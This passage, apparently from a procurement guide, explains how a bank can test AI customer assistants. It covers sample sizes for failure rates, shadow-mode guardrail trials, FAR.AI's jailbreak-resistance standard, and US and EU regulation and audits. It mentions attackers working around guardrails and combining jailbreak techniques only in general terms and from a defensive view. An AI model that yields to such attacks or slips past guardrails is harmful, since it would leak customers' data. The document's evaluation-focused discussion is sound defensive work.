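| Failure rate below 0.1%, no failures found | 3,000 |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, one failure found | 4,750 |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, two failures found | 6,300 |
| One model fails 5% of the time and another 10% | 430 per model |
| One model fails 2% of the time and another 3% | 3,800 per model |
| One model fails 0.1% of the time and another 0.2% | 23,500 per model |

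The figures for a single model with no failures come from the rule of dividing three by the number of tests. For comparisons between failure rates p and q, the formula is:

tests per model ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

A buyer can often use fewer prompts by testing both models on the same ones. Suppose one model fails on 2% of prompts and the other on 3%, and both fail on the same 1.5%. The comparison then depends only on the prompts where one model fails and the other doesn't, and about 1,600 prompts are enough instead of 3,800. If the models rarely fail on the same prompts, testing them on the same set doesn't reduce the number needed.

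Requiring zero failures will often reject a good model. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the bank's limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. If the bank runs 6,300 tests and allows two failures, the chance rises to 39%. But the bank has to choose its rule before testing starts. If it planned 3,000 tests but was willing to extend to 4,750 after finding one failure, a model exactly at the limit would have nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of the intended 5%.

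Few banks could think of 3,000 distinct ways to ask for someone else's balance. If staff write 300 scenarios with ten versions of each and find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is between 0.1% and 1%, depending on how similar the versions are. The bank should report that range.

### A trial in which the guardrail only logs

A bank that already has a chat service can run a new guardrail on it for a few weeks, recording what the guardrail would have blocked without blocking anything. Customers notice nothing, and staff can read the flagged conversations.

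Suppose the trial covers 200,000 messages, of which 200 are harmful, and the guardrail misses 10% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 180 harmful messages and 1,998 harmless ones. Staff could check all 2,178 flagged messages in about 73 hours, at two minutes each, to find out how many customers the guardrail would have wrongly turned away from the bank.

The trial is much worse at measuring misses. The 20 harmful messages that the guardrail missed are among nearly 198,000 others, and a random sample of 5,000 would probably contain one or none. To measure the miss rate, the bank should mix its own harmful test items into the trial and count how many the guardrail flags. Staff can also read the messages that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, but this sample won't give a fair estimate of the overall rate.

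The new guardrail doesn't block anything during the trial, so the bank should leave its existing protections on and keep the assistant away from payments. The miss rate may rise once blocking starts, because people will then have a reason to work around the guardrail.

### Matching the demands to the stakes

OMB's guidance sets stricter requirements for "high-impact" uses, where an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. The category depends on the use, so the same model can be low-risk in one department and high-risk in another.

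Suppose the bank's marketing staff want a model to draft blog posts from published reports. The model has no access to customer data or tools, and an editor reads every post before it is published. The most likely harm is an embarrassing or misleading sentence that the editor misses. The bank could ask for the exact model version, the system card and notice of changes, then run 300 prompts of its own, which would take staff 50 hours to write at ten minutes each. A trial of the guardrail would not be worth the expense.

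The customer assistant needs all seven kinds of evidence, with about 3,000 tests for each harm that has a 0.1% limit, as well as the agent tests and the guardrail trial. Even after it passes, the bank should release it in stages. It could answer general questions first, then read accounts, and make payments only if the earlier stages went well. Fixed limits on payments should stay in place throughout.

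A low-risk model can become high-risk without anyone deciding that it should. If the marketing staff connect their model to customers' emails to personalise offers, a leak becomes possible and 300 prompts are no longer enough. The bank should repeat the classification whenever someone gives a model new data or a new tool.

### What a small buyer can do

A credit union with a dozen staff can't write 3,000 tests, but it may not need to. If it has 20,000 conversations a year and the same share of them are attempts to get someone else's details, it should expect two a year. A test of 300 requests with no failures would put the failure rate below 1%, which means at most one leak in about 50 years. This estimate could be too low if attackers use software to try every small institution they can find, because the number of attempts would then have little to do with the number of customers.

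For a small buyer, limiting what the assistant can do is usually cheaper than testing it. An assistant that answers questions about opening hours and loan rates, and passes everything else to a person, can't leak account details if it has no access to them. The credit union can add account access later if the first year goes well.

Public rankings are more useful to a buyer that can't do much testing, as long as it uses them to rule out weak candidates and not to pick a winner. The best rankings report both how much harmful content a model produces and how often it refuses harmless requests. Scale AI's FORTRESS leaderboard reports both and ranks models by the first.

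Small buyers can also share the work. Several credit unions could each write 300 requests and pool them, keeping the set private. They would also need to share their results, which federal agencies have mostly failed to do. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing storm damage struggled to distinguish between types of home. They told the vendor but didn't record the problem. GAO warns that colleagues elsewhere who use the same contract may not benefit from what the FEMA staff learned. It recommended that four agencies require staff to collect such lessons, and all four agreed.

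### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards

Some buyers will prefer to use an existing requirement, such as the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI published with its leaderboard in July 2026. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, version 1.0 defines a base set of popular jailbreak techniques, and methods for combining them, that a frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI built the standard only from defences developers already use, so a developer that fails can't easily claim that it's impossible to meet. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it in public purchases.

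FAR.AI acknowledges that a fail is more informative than a pass. If a model fails, attackers can break it with techniques that competing models already resist, but other techniques may still work on a model that passes.

The larger problem for the bank is that FAR.AI's tests cover help with weapons and cyberattacks, but not fraud or leaked account details. A fail would be a good reason to ask what else the developer has left unfixed, but a pass would be little evidence that the assistant is safe with customers' money. The standard makes more sense for a government. If one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will probably try another, so the public's safety depends partly on the weakest model available. A government that refuses to buy weak models gives their developers a reason to improve them, even if no civil servant would ever ask for help with a weapon.

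*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, states that there is no agreed way to tell whether safeguards work or to compare them across models, and makes seven recommendations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* offers five principles that form a step-by-step plan. A buyer that puts any of these into a contract should name the version, especially because FAR.AI plans to keep raising its standard.

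### What law and guidance provide

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documentation to "downstream providers", companies that build the model into their own systems. The documentation must help them understand what the model can and can't do, and it covers matters such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy and the technical requirements for using the model. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a standard form for this information. A bank that builds its own assistant for the EU market can ask for the documents, but if it buys a finished chatbot, the documents go to the chatbot's maker. The minimum contents don't include failure rates on safety tests, so the bank has to negotiate for those.

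The code also covers systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents an open system that produces evidence about these risks and reports the results in a "Systemic Risk Index". Such public evidence may help buyers check developers' claims, but it won't measure how often an assistant leaks account information.

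In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers guidance but sets no pass mark. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, recommends testing before deployment so that organisations can fix problems or manage the risks. NIST officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. A NIST centre is working on evaluation methods that others can use. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget is more specific about purchases, but it applies to federal agencies. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's review still had difficulty working out how to test AI.

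Illinois has gone further than other states on audits. SB 315, signed in July, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, from 1 January 2028, requires yearly independent audits of whether developers comply with the law (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

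The Illinois law would help the bank only indirectly. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the law, like those in California and New York, concentrates on frontier models and the most severe harms, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The bank therefore couldn't sue under it. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Those reports go to state officials, so a buyer that wants to hear as quickly has to put that in the contract. 72 hours is a useful figure to propose, since the largest developers will have to meet it anyway.

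California's AB 1405, which regulates auditors, became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or carry out a "covered" audit, which assesses controls needed to comply with state law. A private test that the bank commissions for its own purposes would usually fall outside this definition. Registration isn't an endorsement, and the state must publish a statement saying so.

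The bank can still copy AB 1405's terms when it hires a tester. Under the law, auditors may not assess their own work or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though they may accept reasonable payment for the audit. They may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the audited company in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the subject of the audit. Their report has to describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that they didn't assess and any material gaps in their access. Meeting that requirement would improve many published safety reports. However, the auditor gives the report to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require the company to show it to customers.

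California's governor signed a companion bill, SB 813, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that the bill sets out how outside organisations can check AI systems for compliance with state law. A California State Assembly analysis written before the bill passed describes a plan for two sets of standards, one for meeting legal requirements and a more advanced one for exceeding them. If the final scheme keeps both sets, a buyer will need to ask which one a model met.

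### Cost and confidentiality

Testing on this scale takes a lot of work. Writing 3,000 requests at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's time, and the bank has more than one harm to test. Skilled people are also scarce, and officials at all five agencies in GAO's review had trouble getting access to them. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs also complained that ordinary contracts can take two years to award, by which time what they are buying is no longer innovative.

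These are good reasons to reserve the tests for harms that matter, but not to skip them for a customer assistant. At £40 an hour, writing the 3,000 requests would cost £20,000, a fifth of what the bank estimates one leak would cost. The bank can also reuse most of the requests on the next model. GSA similarly runs the same set of performance tests on leading models over time for USAi, partly to decide whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices.

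A buyer can also spread the cost by starting small. Maven's officials gave relatively small contracts to several vendors and tested their systems before committing to larger purchases. A trial may also save money if it leads the buyer to end a project early. Before full deployment, the Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a system for spotting signs of suicidal thoughts in survey answers, because it didn't improve on existing methods enough to justify the extra cost.

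Vendors' objections about confidentiality are partly justified. The Frontier Model Forum argues against publishing everything about a test because some details are dangerous, some are legally protected, and published questions may end up in later models' training data. As a compromise, it suggests releasing some of the prompts or data and withholding the rest. Because the Forum represents major developers, a buyer can fairly ask its members to do at least this much.

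A vendor that won't show sensitive evidence to customers can show it to an independent auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading AI companies. Several contributors belong to organisations that test or certify products and could gain from more demand for audits, but the basic idea is sound. Accountants already check companies' private records and publish an opinion that investors can use.

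The bank should ask to choose which test items it sees, because a vendor that picks 50 responses itself can leave out the worst. If the vendor numbers all its test items and the bank picks 50 numbers at random, the vendor still keeps most of the test secret. If the model failed 5% of the items, the bank would have only about an 8% chance of seeing no failures.
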